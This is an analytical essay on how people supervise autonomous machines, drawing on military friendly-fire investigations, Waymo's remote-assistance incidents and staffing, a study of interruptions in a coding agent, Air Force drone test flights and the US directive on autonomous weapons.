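Investigators know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the Patriot launchers to ready, because it believed the evidence available after the launch should have led the officer to stop the interceptor. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. To judge the officer fairly, the board would have needed to know how often the same signs appear when the missile is real. If they appear in most real attacks, an officer who aborts whenever they appear will let missiles through. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials similarly called the Gettysburg shootdown preventable, but that can be true even if few crews would have prevented it that night.

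The cause investigators find also depends on where they look. When the destroyer John S. McCain hit a tanker near the Strait of Malacca in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy first blamed the crew. *Machine Failing* (2024) reports that later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. It argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops software also contributed to the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. Finding a human mistake therefore does not show that the machine was well designed, especially when the organisation that chose the machine runs the investigation.

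Even a careful investigation depends on what the equipment recorded. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first public account, which said the airliner was diving outside its air corridor. Without the tapes, that account might have gone uncorrected. But the tapes did not record what the captain and the air adviser, the two people whose attention mattered most, did at their consoles, so investigators had to rely on memory for that.

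Selection bias is a bigger problem for judging whether people are a good safeguard. Suppose uncrewed aircraft wrongly label 100 airliners hostile, and watch officers overrule 95 of those labels. If the other five airliners are shot down, investigators will find that the officer failed to intervene in every case they study. The 95 successes may leave only log entries. A reader of the five investigations would conclude that officers never catch the machine's errors, when they catch 95 per cent of them.

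The BEA partly avoided this problem by studying 13 earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews all kept control, yet there was little sign that they had followed the official procedure for unreliable airspeed. The Air France flight differed from theirs in its climb, so skipping the procedure is not enough to explain the accident.

The military cases provide little evidence for such a comparison. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriots nearly engaged friendly aircraft in 1991. These incidents might have shown how operators stopped a wrong engagement, but no one studied them systematically. The day before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 that the ship's crew considered a possible threat. Crowe's review covers the episode in one sentence and does not explain how the crew decided to hold fire.

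## Records from deployed machines that ask people for help

Accident investigators mostly study cases in which people failed to correct a machine. Companies that run driverless cars also have records of ordinary cases, because they log each request a car sends to a person. Much of the published detail comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

### How a driverless car asks for help

In *remote assistance*, as the industry defines it, a person elsewhere gives a vehicle information or advice, and the vehicle decides whether and how to act on it safely. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes this definition in the driverless lorry company's answers to questions that US senator Edward Markey sent to seven companies in February 2026.

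In its reply to Markey, Waymo says that a car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation where more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed alone. The car still makes the decision, so the request is closer to the questions that Fong's robot sent in 2001, such as "Are these rocks?", than to a handover request.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that finds an unusual arrangement of cones and asks a worker which lane they close. The worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. In harder cases, the worker can propose a path or tell the car to use a particular lane. The car checks a proposed path against what its sensors detect. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist is about to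 cross in front of it.

While a car waits for a worker to answer, it keeps driving or stops, whichever it calculates to be safer. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a worker answers. If a car loses its connection, it looks for a safe place to pull over.

Waymo's workers cannot drive the cars remotely, with one exception. A specially trained worker can prompt a car that has stopped in a fast lane to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles per hour, though by February 2026 Waymo had used this only in training. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

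Waymo says a reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but gives no exact figure. It reports that sending data one way takes about 150 milliseconds for workers in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticises the longer delay, but an extra tenth of a second matters little when the worker needs several seconds to understand the scene. The slowest replies matter much more for estimating *t*, the chance that help arrives in time, and Waymo has not published how long they take.

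The latest staffing figure, from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), is about 70 workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Seventy people working without a pause could give the cars about 42 million seconds of attention a week. The cars drove about 4 million miles a week, so they could have received at most 10.6 seconds of attention per mile. If a worker took 30 seconds to reply, the workers could answer no more than one request every 2.8 miles. The real rate must have been lower, because they also dealt with collisions, checked whether cars were clean, and waited between requests.

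### When the person gives the wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody crashed. These findings are preliminary and come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

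In this incident, the car asked for help when it was unsure, as designers want, and the person made the mistake. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice. That claim is more plausible when a person suggests a path than when a person answers a factual question. A car can reject a path because its sensors detect a cyclist, but it has less basis for rejecting an answer to a question it could not settle itself.

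It could still combine the answer with its own estimate. Suppose a car calculates an 80 per cent chance that a bus's signals are active, and workers answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. After one "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 17 per cent.

That is far too high to drive past children. The car should stay where it is and ask a second worker. If that worker independently answered "No", the chance would fall to about 1 per cent. A watch officer with enough time could likewise seek a second opinion when a colleague's answer contradicts the aircraft's label.

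In March 2026, the NTSB was still investigating why the car passed the bus. One question in the Senate report is whether the worker had a US driving licence, but the worker was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain the error. Waymo assesses its workers on speed as well as accuracy, which could encourage hasty answers, although there is no evidence that it did so here.

### The San Francisco power failure

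On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at its peak and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But under a rule from the company's early days, the cars sometimes asked a worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo does not say how many requests there were or how long the cars waited.

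The company paused the service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began sending cars information about regional power failures so they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for police and firefighters.

More workers might not have cleared the streets quickly. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars might have had to move first. A worker who answers one car at a time, without seeing the whole street, may help a car that still can't move because another is blocking it.

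### Why the average number of requests is misleading

A team with plenty of spare capacity can still fall behind. Suppose ten workers look after 300 cars, and each reply takes 30 seconds. The team can answer 20 requests a minute. Each car normally asks for help about once every 30 minutes, so about ten requests arrive each minute and the workers are busy half the time.

If the cars ask for help independently of one another, the standard formula for such queues predicts that only about 4 per cent of requests have to wait for a free worker, and that more than 20 requests arrive in about one minute out of every 600.

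Now suppose the power fails in an area with 150 of the cars. Each of them reaches a dark junction two minutes after leaving the last one, and always asks before crossing. If *W* is the time in minutes from a request to its reply, each affected car asks once every 2 + *W* minutes, and each of the others once every 30 + *W*. The queue grows until requests arrive no faster than the workers can answer them:

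150 / (2 + *W*) + 150 / (30 + *W*) = 20.

This gives a *W* of about 7.4 minutes. The affected cars spend almost four-fifths of their time waiting, and cars elsewhere in the city wait just as long unless the team gives them priority.

| Response to the power failure | Time from request to reply |
|---|---|
| No change | 7.4 minutes |
| Double the number of workers | 2.2 minutes |
| Cars cross nine in ten dark junctions without asking | about half a minute |

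The table shows why Waymo changed the cars' behaviour. The change also follows from the takeover rule. A long queue lowers *t*, so a car should carry on alone at a lower level of confidence. The gain depends on the cars being right at the junctions they cross without asking. Waymo could support its decision by publishing how often a worker's reply at a dark junction changed what the car did. If replies almost never changed it, the old requests added delay and very little safety.

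Companies can also reduce the number of cars. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, makes fewer cars available or brings in more staff.

A navy cannot always withdraw its aircraft when the officer is busy, and an enemy can deliberately make many of them unsure at once. Suppose four aircraft are each tracking ten contacts when a jammer makes all 40 labels doubtful. If each check takes 15 seconds, the officer needs ten minutes to check them all. The aircraft would have to send the most urgent ones first, and the crew would have to decide beforehand what happens to the rest.

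### The freeway incidents

Requests for help form a queue only when machines send them. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed sections of freeway, and the main question is whether the cars had detected a problem.

| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened | Did the cars recognise the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | Cars passed ramp closure signs and entered roadworks six times | No, according to Waymo |
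| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes | Some may have |
| 5 November | US 101, near Burlingame | Three cars entered an active closure | Not stated |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | A car tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic | Not stated |

The first two rows come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It covers a recall of 3,871 vehicles, which Waymo carried out by updating their software. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

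The November incidents showed that the update had not solved the problem. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones with workers in them (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. In the police incident, an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then issued two more recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important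 Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026), and one concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

The Phoenix incidents were probably silent failures, since Waymo says the cars did not recognise the closures. The May incidents are harder to classify because Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. A car that detects the cones but steers between them to avoid a lorry has chosen the wrong action, though it may be rightly confident that it has seen cones.

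Waymo's cars have made that kind of error elsewhere. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, would slow down when they detected a possibly impassable flood but might not stop.

A passenger in one of the cars in the May incidents told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached the merging lanes. Erratic movement can be a sign that software is switching between plans, and an observer might have taken it as a warning. But it is weak evidence that the car had estimated its own confidence as low, and the recall report does not mention any request for help.

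Waymo's workers respond to requests and do not monitor cars that have sent none, so nobody was in a position to notice the problem unless a car recognized that it was unsure and asked for help. A person watching the whole fleet on 19 April or 18 May might have noticed the pattern after the first one or two cars and kept the others away, if the incidents were far enough apart.

The June changes partly achieved this. Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures, so the cars have evidence that does not depend on their cameras, much as the watch officer has a civil flight schedule. It also made more remote assistance available after a car enters a construction zone. These measures failed at the November closure, for reasons not given in the public accounts.

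### The crash record

Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which used a broader count of crashes, also found that Waymo vehicles crashed much less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

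The freeway incidents are consistent with this record because an injury count excludes cars that drive through roadworks without hitting anyone. The total also combines many kinds of driving, so a serious weakness in one rare situation barely changes it, just as errors over the strait had little effect on the aircraft's overall accuracy. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer adds that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so past results may not apply to its current cars.

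The average is the more useful figure for a passenger choosing how to cross a city, but a road crew working behind cones needs to know how often the cars fail to recognise cones. Nobody can calculate that unless Waymo publishes its freeway miles and its encounters with closures. The crash figures also measure the cars and their remote workers together, so nobody can tell from them how much safety the workers add, or how the cars would do if the workers were too busy to answer.

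### Software agents that stop to ask

Like the watch officer, programmers who use coding agents can interrupt the machine without waiting for a request. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), using records from its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent carry out every action without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one human message and the next.

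Experienced users therefore seem to move from approving actions beforehand to monitoring the agent, so they have to interrupt it to stop a bad action. The rise in interruptions is a hopeful sign that they still pay attention. It does not show that they catch as many errors as before, because the records do not identify which turns were wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who dislike the agent probably give up before they reach 750 sessions.

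The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it. It most often paused to offer a choice between approaches, while people most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction. Many of the agent's pauses were therefore about what the user wanted. An agent can ask good questions of that kind and still be badly overconfident about whether its code works, as Kaddour and colleagues found other coding agents to be.

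### Missing records and military crews

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their workers intervene. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of performance, since cars resolve most of them unaided, and that detailed figures would help competitors. The first argument is reasonable, but it is a reason to publish better figures, such as how often a reply changed the car's plan and how often the reply was wrong.

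Even complete request logs would show only when a car asked for help. An engineer can work out afterwards whether each request was needed, but to count silent failures, they also have to examine a sample of the occasions when the car did not ask. A low request rate or a low interruption rate can come from a machine that is usually right or from one that often fails silently.

Remote workers and programmers also have advantages that a crew under attack lacks. A car can usually stop, and a programmer can usually undo a change to the code. Remote workers are often asked about something plainly visible on video, such as a row of cones, whereas the watch officer may have only a radar track. Taking over a machine in person can also take longer than the officer has, even on a city street. During a shooting in Austin in 2026, a police officer took about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo car and nearly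 a minute to disengage the software and drive the car away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

The shared-cause problem is likely to be worse for a crew, because the same jamming that makes the aircraft unsure can cut the link it uses to ask for help. Waymo's training is easier to transfer to a navy. Its workers practise on recordings of real events and must requalify every six months for the types of request they handle. A navy could do the same with recorded contacts whose identity it later established, including some that the aircraft got wrong without sending a request.

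## What flight tests, operators and rules say

Waymo's records cover hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but military crews have far less experience with autonomous teammates. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that the US Air Force expects its first collaborative combat aircraft to enter service around the end of the decade. For now, most public evidence about supervising these aircraft is testimony from test pilots and commanders, with hardly any measurements.

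### A wrong turn on a test flight

Major Greg Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate one of these aircraft, the YFQ-42A. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes the first live flight in which the autonomy software shared by these aircraft took control of one of them. The software had to hold a set altitude and speed and work out which way to turn to stay inside a marked area. Search considers this easy for a person or for an autopilot that follows fixed rules.

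The aircraft made what Search calls an "inappropriate turn". Search overrode it and put it on a heading the team had chosen before the flight, which reduced the chance that it would turn unexpectedly again and hit another aircraft.

Search only had to recognise that the turn was wrong, not find out why the aircraft had turned. In the takeover rule, choosing the response beforehand raises *t*, because the pilot has less to work out, and also raises *r* if the team has checked that the heading leads through clear air. Neither advantage is certain in combat, where the chosen heading may lead towards an enemy fighter by the time the pilot needs it. The team could also call on an expert in the software, which a combat crew probably could not.

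The essay doesn't explain what caused the turn or where it would have taken the aircraft, and one event cannot show how often such turns happen.

### Behaviour that is both unexpected and correct

Aircrews have traditionally treated a surprise as a malfunction and tried to fix it, or kept to a ranked list of limits. Search argues that these approaches no longer work for software built to find solutions its operator has not thought of. Its behaviour can be "both correct and unexpected", and a crew that overrides everything it doesn't understand loses the benefit of such an aircraft. The earlier patrol area with one corner closed is based on Search's example. An aircraft that cuts across the area instead of following the boundary may be covering more ground.

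The claim is plausible, but the test flight doesn't support it, because the unexpected turn was wrong and treating it as a malfunction worked. Search's examples of good surprises are hypothetical.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, gave a more familiar example on a panel recorded in AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026). A navigation app recommends an odd route, and the driver ignores it because they don't know about a wreck on the usual road. After this goes badly 10 or 15 times, the driver starts following the app. The driver learns to do this by getting stuck in traffic, but a watch officer who overrules an aircraft may never find out whether it was right.

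### The proposed manual

Search wants the Air Force to write one manual for supervising all types of autonomous aircraft, since they share much of their software. The Air Force already has manuals for flight testing and medical evacuation that apply across aircraft types. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating instructions for collaborative combat aircraft. Search reviewed them and finds no guidance, there or elsewhere, that teaches operators to judge whether a machine behaving unexpectedly is working well or broken.

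The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the machine. Software trained to support ground troops from a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to the same support task in an area of a different shape, even though a human pilot would find the new shape trivial. The experiments on predicting behaviour support this part of the proposal, because people who judge a machine by what humans find difficult often predict its performance badly.

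Operators would also get a "heatmap" from simulations, showing how reliable the machine is at each task in different conditions. For example, the map might show that an aircraft stays inside a rectangular area in 99 per cent of runs, but inside an L-shaped area in only 80 per cent. This would give the crew an estimate of *q* that doesn't depend on the machine's own confidence, so it could warn them about some silent failures.

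Such a map could go out of date quickly. Search points out that a bug in the latest update can cause errors however much training data the software has had. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, told the AFA panel that he wants to update the aircraft's mission software overnight or even between sorties. With six conditions that each take four values, as in the earlier example, a map has 4,096 squares for each task. The Air Force would need about 6,800 simulators running in real time to complete 100 ten-minute runs for every square in a ten-hour night. Faster simulators would reduce that number, but with 100 runs per square and 90 per cent reliability, each estimate would still have a standard error of 3 percentage points.

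Before a mission, operators would compare the inputs they expect with those in the machine's training. This could reveal an oddly shaped patrol area, but not a decoy the enemy has never used. Search also warns that sensors may provide worse data in flight than the software was trained on.

The last part of the proposal treats the operator's free attention as part of the risk. Search says one person can fly only one drone when landing it with a joystick, but potentially hundreds when the drones are patrolling fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing towards an enemy might be able to send a command only once every five minutes. If an error arises at a random moment and someone has to correct it within a minute, the pilot will be able to send a command in time in only one case in five.

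With *t* at 0.2 and the other figures from the watch officer's example unchanged, the takeover threshold falls to 0.85 − 5/20 = 0.60. The pilot should therefore let a decision stand if it has a 65 per cent chance of being right, although an officer with an even chance of finishing should overrule it. The difference comes entirely from workload, which is a good reason to include workload in the manual. However, Search does not test the manual or give a formula for combining its parts.

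### The case for treating surprise as a malfunction

The older rule has a major advantage that Search's essay underrates. A crew's surprise comes from its own expectations, so it can reveal an error that the machine hasn't detected. The rule is also quick to apply, and it protects other pilots, who plan their movements around what they expect the aircraft to do.

The Air Force has built trust by avoiding surprises. Helfrich told the panel that recent flights had gone as the team expected, after thousands of simulated runs. Cropsey argued for starting with narrow tasks, so that people can still judge whether an output makes sense for its input. Shannon Pallone of the Space Force described removing automation from one system because the battle managers could not explain its answers to their superiors. She thought the automation could return once the battle managers understood how it reached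 its answers.

Whether the older rule is right depends on how often a surprising move is wrong and how safe the recovery is. Suppose an early version of the software turns the wrong way 5 per cent of the time, and a mature version 0.5 per cent of the time. Suppose also that every wrong turn surprises the crew, as do 5 per cent of the correct ones. Then about 49 per cent of the early version's surprising turns are correct, compared with 91 per cent of the mature version's.

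Suppose also that the pre-planned heading is safe 99 per cent of the time on a test range and 85 per cent in combat. If a recovery counts as a loss of 1, a bad outcome counts as a loss of 100, and the crew finishes in time in 90 per cent of cases, the takeover rule gives these results.

| Software and setting | Surprising turns that are right | Take over below | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, test range | 49% | 98% | Recover |
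| Mature version, test range | 91% | 98% | Recover |
| Early version, combat | 49% | 84% | Recover |
| Mature version, combat | 91% | 84% | Leave it alone |

The older rule is right on the test range, even for very good software, because recovery there has little downside and is almost always safe. In combat, it would make a crew interfere too often with a mature machine. Judging each surprise separately could be better than any fixed rule, but only if the crew has time and can tell good surprises from bad ones.

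A manual that taught crews to predict their aircraft better would strengthen the older rule, because they would have more reason to treat a surprise as a malfunction. If a crew knew the mature version so well that only 0.5 per cent of the aircraft's correct turns surprised them, about half of the remaining surprises would be errors, and the crew should recover even in combat.

Crews could also combine the two approaches. Helfrich distinguishes *flight autonomy*, which follows waypoints and keeps the aircraft from crashing, from *mission autonomy*, which chooses tactics within the limits that flight autonomy sets. A crew could treat any breach of those limits, such as leaving the patrol area, as a malfunction, and judge surprising tactics within them on their merits. This works only if the limits are correct and the crew knows them by heart.

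### Data overload and trust

Pilots need attention to judge surprises, and commanders worry that they will have little to spare. At a military simulation conference on 1 December 2026, Cropsey said that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators, and that connecting more sensors risked "drowning people in the data". He wants decisions to feel as intuitive as using a phone, whose simple screen hides complex electronics. Trevithick notes that past proposals range from three to eight uncrewed aircraft per crewed fighter. In the earlier example, just four uncrewed aircraft sent the watch officer twice as many labels as one person could check.

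Cropsey buys aircraft and hears from operators, but gave no workload figures to support the statement. It is consistent with the simulator studies, in which faulty aircraft required more mental effort from fighter pilots. But a simple display can remove signs of doubt, for example when software merges conflicting assessments from four aircraft into one score. Phone users can tolerate not knowing how their phones work because a phone's mistakes are usually obvious and harmless.

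The amount of data pilots want seems to change with experience. According to Helfrich, pilots who first tried a cockpit tablet for controlling the aircraft kept asking for more data, as if they were flying it themselves. Once they got used to the tablet, they wanted less, and told newcomers that they could call up the extra information but would not need it. Pilots later used the tablet in a live F-22 flight, which Helfrich said matched the simulations.

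This is a sensible argument for keeping details one tap away. It is weaker evidence that the pilots had learned how much to trust the aircraft, because people also look at less data when they become complacent. To tell learned trust from complacency, the Air Force would have to plant errors in the simulation and see whether experienced pilots still caught them.

Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall believes that simulations and exercises will be key to building trust before combat, according to *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026). *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that leaders and operators will also need new doctrine, training and permissions.

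Michael Hiatt, an executive at the counter-drone company Epirus, says trust is crucial when operators have only seconds to respond to a threat. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that he expects people to start in the loop and eventually move outside it. Epirus sells such defences, so Hiatt has an interest in operators trusting them. Operators with seconds to act have to rely on trust they formed earlier, so it is important that this trust is accurate.

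### Debriefing the machine

Fighter pilots learn much of what they know about one another in debriefs, meetings after a flight to work out why it went as it did. An autonomous aircraft cannot explain itself in the same way, so Helfrich's team holds virtual debriefs using a simulator that records the commands the software gave and the inputs that led to them. Pilots and engineers then decide whether they are comfortable with the behaviour or want to change it. Helfrich acknowledges that the records do not explain everything.

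Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre run by MIT, has built an AI assistant called ARCADE to make such reviews faster. It takes in the mission plan and flight data, and pilots can question it as if it were the aircraft's pilot. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the project, points out that people could find the answers in the raw data, but a debrief may raise dozens of questions. The laboratory has given a prototype to the Air Force's experimental unit for these aircraft and is using the unit's comments to improve it, but has not published test results.

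ARCADE puts a second AI system between the pilots and the first one. Its developers recognise that the second system could invent answers, and that commercial language models don't know fighter pilots' vocabulary. Pilots can check the answer to "What did the radar show at 10:42?" against the log. "Why did it turn left?" is a more dangerous question, because a fluent but wrong explanation could give them a false idea of how the aircraft behaves. In Hong and Roth's experiment, a language model's explanations made people more confident without clearly improving their predictions.

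In a fair test of ARCADE, pilots would predict the aircraft's actions on a new mission after debriefing with and without it. Debriefs could also be used to measure what share of the aircraft's surprising moves are right, because the choice between Search's approach and the older rule depends on that share. If reviewers judged 36 of 40 surprising moves right, the estimate would be 90 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be from 77 to 96 per cent. That range includes the combat threshold of 84 per cent in the table, so a squadron would need more than 40 cases to settle the question. Reviewers would need to judge each move by the information the aircraft had at the time, since a bad move can end well.

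### Which sources pilots trust

Pilots already have to choose between instruments that disagree. *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* surveyed 108 airline, corporate and general aviation pilots about conflicts in weather, traffic and navigation information. Weather conflicts were the most common, usually between a certified system in the instrument panel and an uncertified app on an electronic flight bag, the tablet that has replaced many paper charts and manuals.

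Most of the pilots trusted the certified system, saying that it was accurate, reliable and up to date and that they knew the source. Most also acted on it because they trusted it, had trained with it and had to use it under the rules. They also said it showed the more hazardous situation.

The survey relied on what pilots remembered and reported, and it did not establish which source was right. The pilots' reasons also overlap, so it is hard to know whether they would still follow the certified system if no rule required it. If they follow it mainly because of the rule, a navy could strongly influence how crews choose between conflicting sources by stating which one takes priority, even when that source is wrong.

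Acting on the more hazardous reading makes sense for weather. If flying into a storm is 50 times as bad as taking a detour, a pilot should turn away whenever the chance of a storm is above 2 per cent. The watch officer has no equally cautious choice, because either mistake could be disastrous.

Crews also find it harder to rely on certification when software changes often. A pilot can use the same certified weather radar for years, but Helfrich wants to be able to change an aircraft's tactics between flights. The crew would need to know which version the testers had approved and what had changed since.

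### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US rules for autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers training much more fully than uncertainty or time.

| Question | Requirement in the 2023 text | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Must the machine show doubt? | It must give "transparent feedback on system status" | Whether status includes confidence |
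| Must the crew learn its limits? | Yes, for realistic conditions that include enemy action | Whether crews must show they can predict its behaviour |
| Must the crew have time to intervene? | An "operator-supervised" weapon must let operators stop it before unacceptable damage occurs | How many seconds that means |

The rule closest to a handover request requires a weapon to stop or get more input from the operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. Like handover requests, the rule does not protect against silent failures.

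The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and its 2023 revision both require displays that trained operators can readily understand, but the revision gives the example of clearly showing which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. This change could help prevent another accident like the second Patriot shootdown. The revision also adds a requirement for technology that relevant personnel can explain. Scharre (2023) connects this requirement to the spread of deep neural networks, which are often hard to interpret.

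Organisations, though not operators, are already required to do part of what Search proposes. Before the military fields a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that someone is monitoring changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use that could cause failures. After an update, testers must check that critical safety features still work and identify any new operating states. Search proposes giving the crew these results in a form they could use on the day of an operation.

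The directive is closer to the older rule on surprises. It requires people to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, and it counts a "perceived" loss of intended function as a failure. An unexpected move can still be what the commander intended, so the directive does not forbid Search's approach, but it does not help an operator tell whether an unexpected move was intended.

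Some systems that matter to a watch officer fall outside some or all of these rules. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not by itself cover an aircraft that only labels contacts, even if a ship fires because of the label. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, when people have the least time to intervene, must follow the general rules but don't need the special senior review.

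The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is also vague. The Arms Control Association points out that neither version explains what "appropriate" means. A defence official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. Yet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, given earlier, covers systems with on-the-loop control at most.

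The NATO working group's conditions for meaningful human control, described earlier, include time to act and the ability to predict the system, but do not specifically require the machine to show uncertainty. McDermott and colleagues' guide for MITRE recommends showing uncertainty and alerting operators early enough to intervene, but it is advice to engineers and has no legal force. A navy that wanted all three protections for its crews would have to combine these sources and add its own figures, such as a minimum number of seconds for each type of decision.

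The US requirements may also change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Gallego. Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, warning against shortening tests or limiting operators' ability to exercise judgement. Faster approval could get a useful correction to crews sooner. But if it came from fewer tests, crews would know less about where the new software fails and would discover more of its errors in flight.
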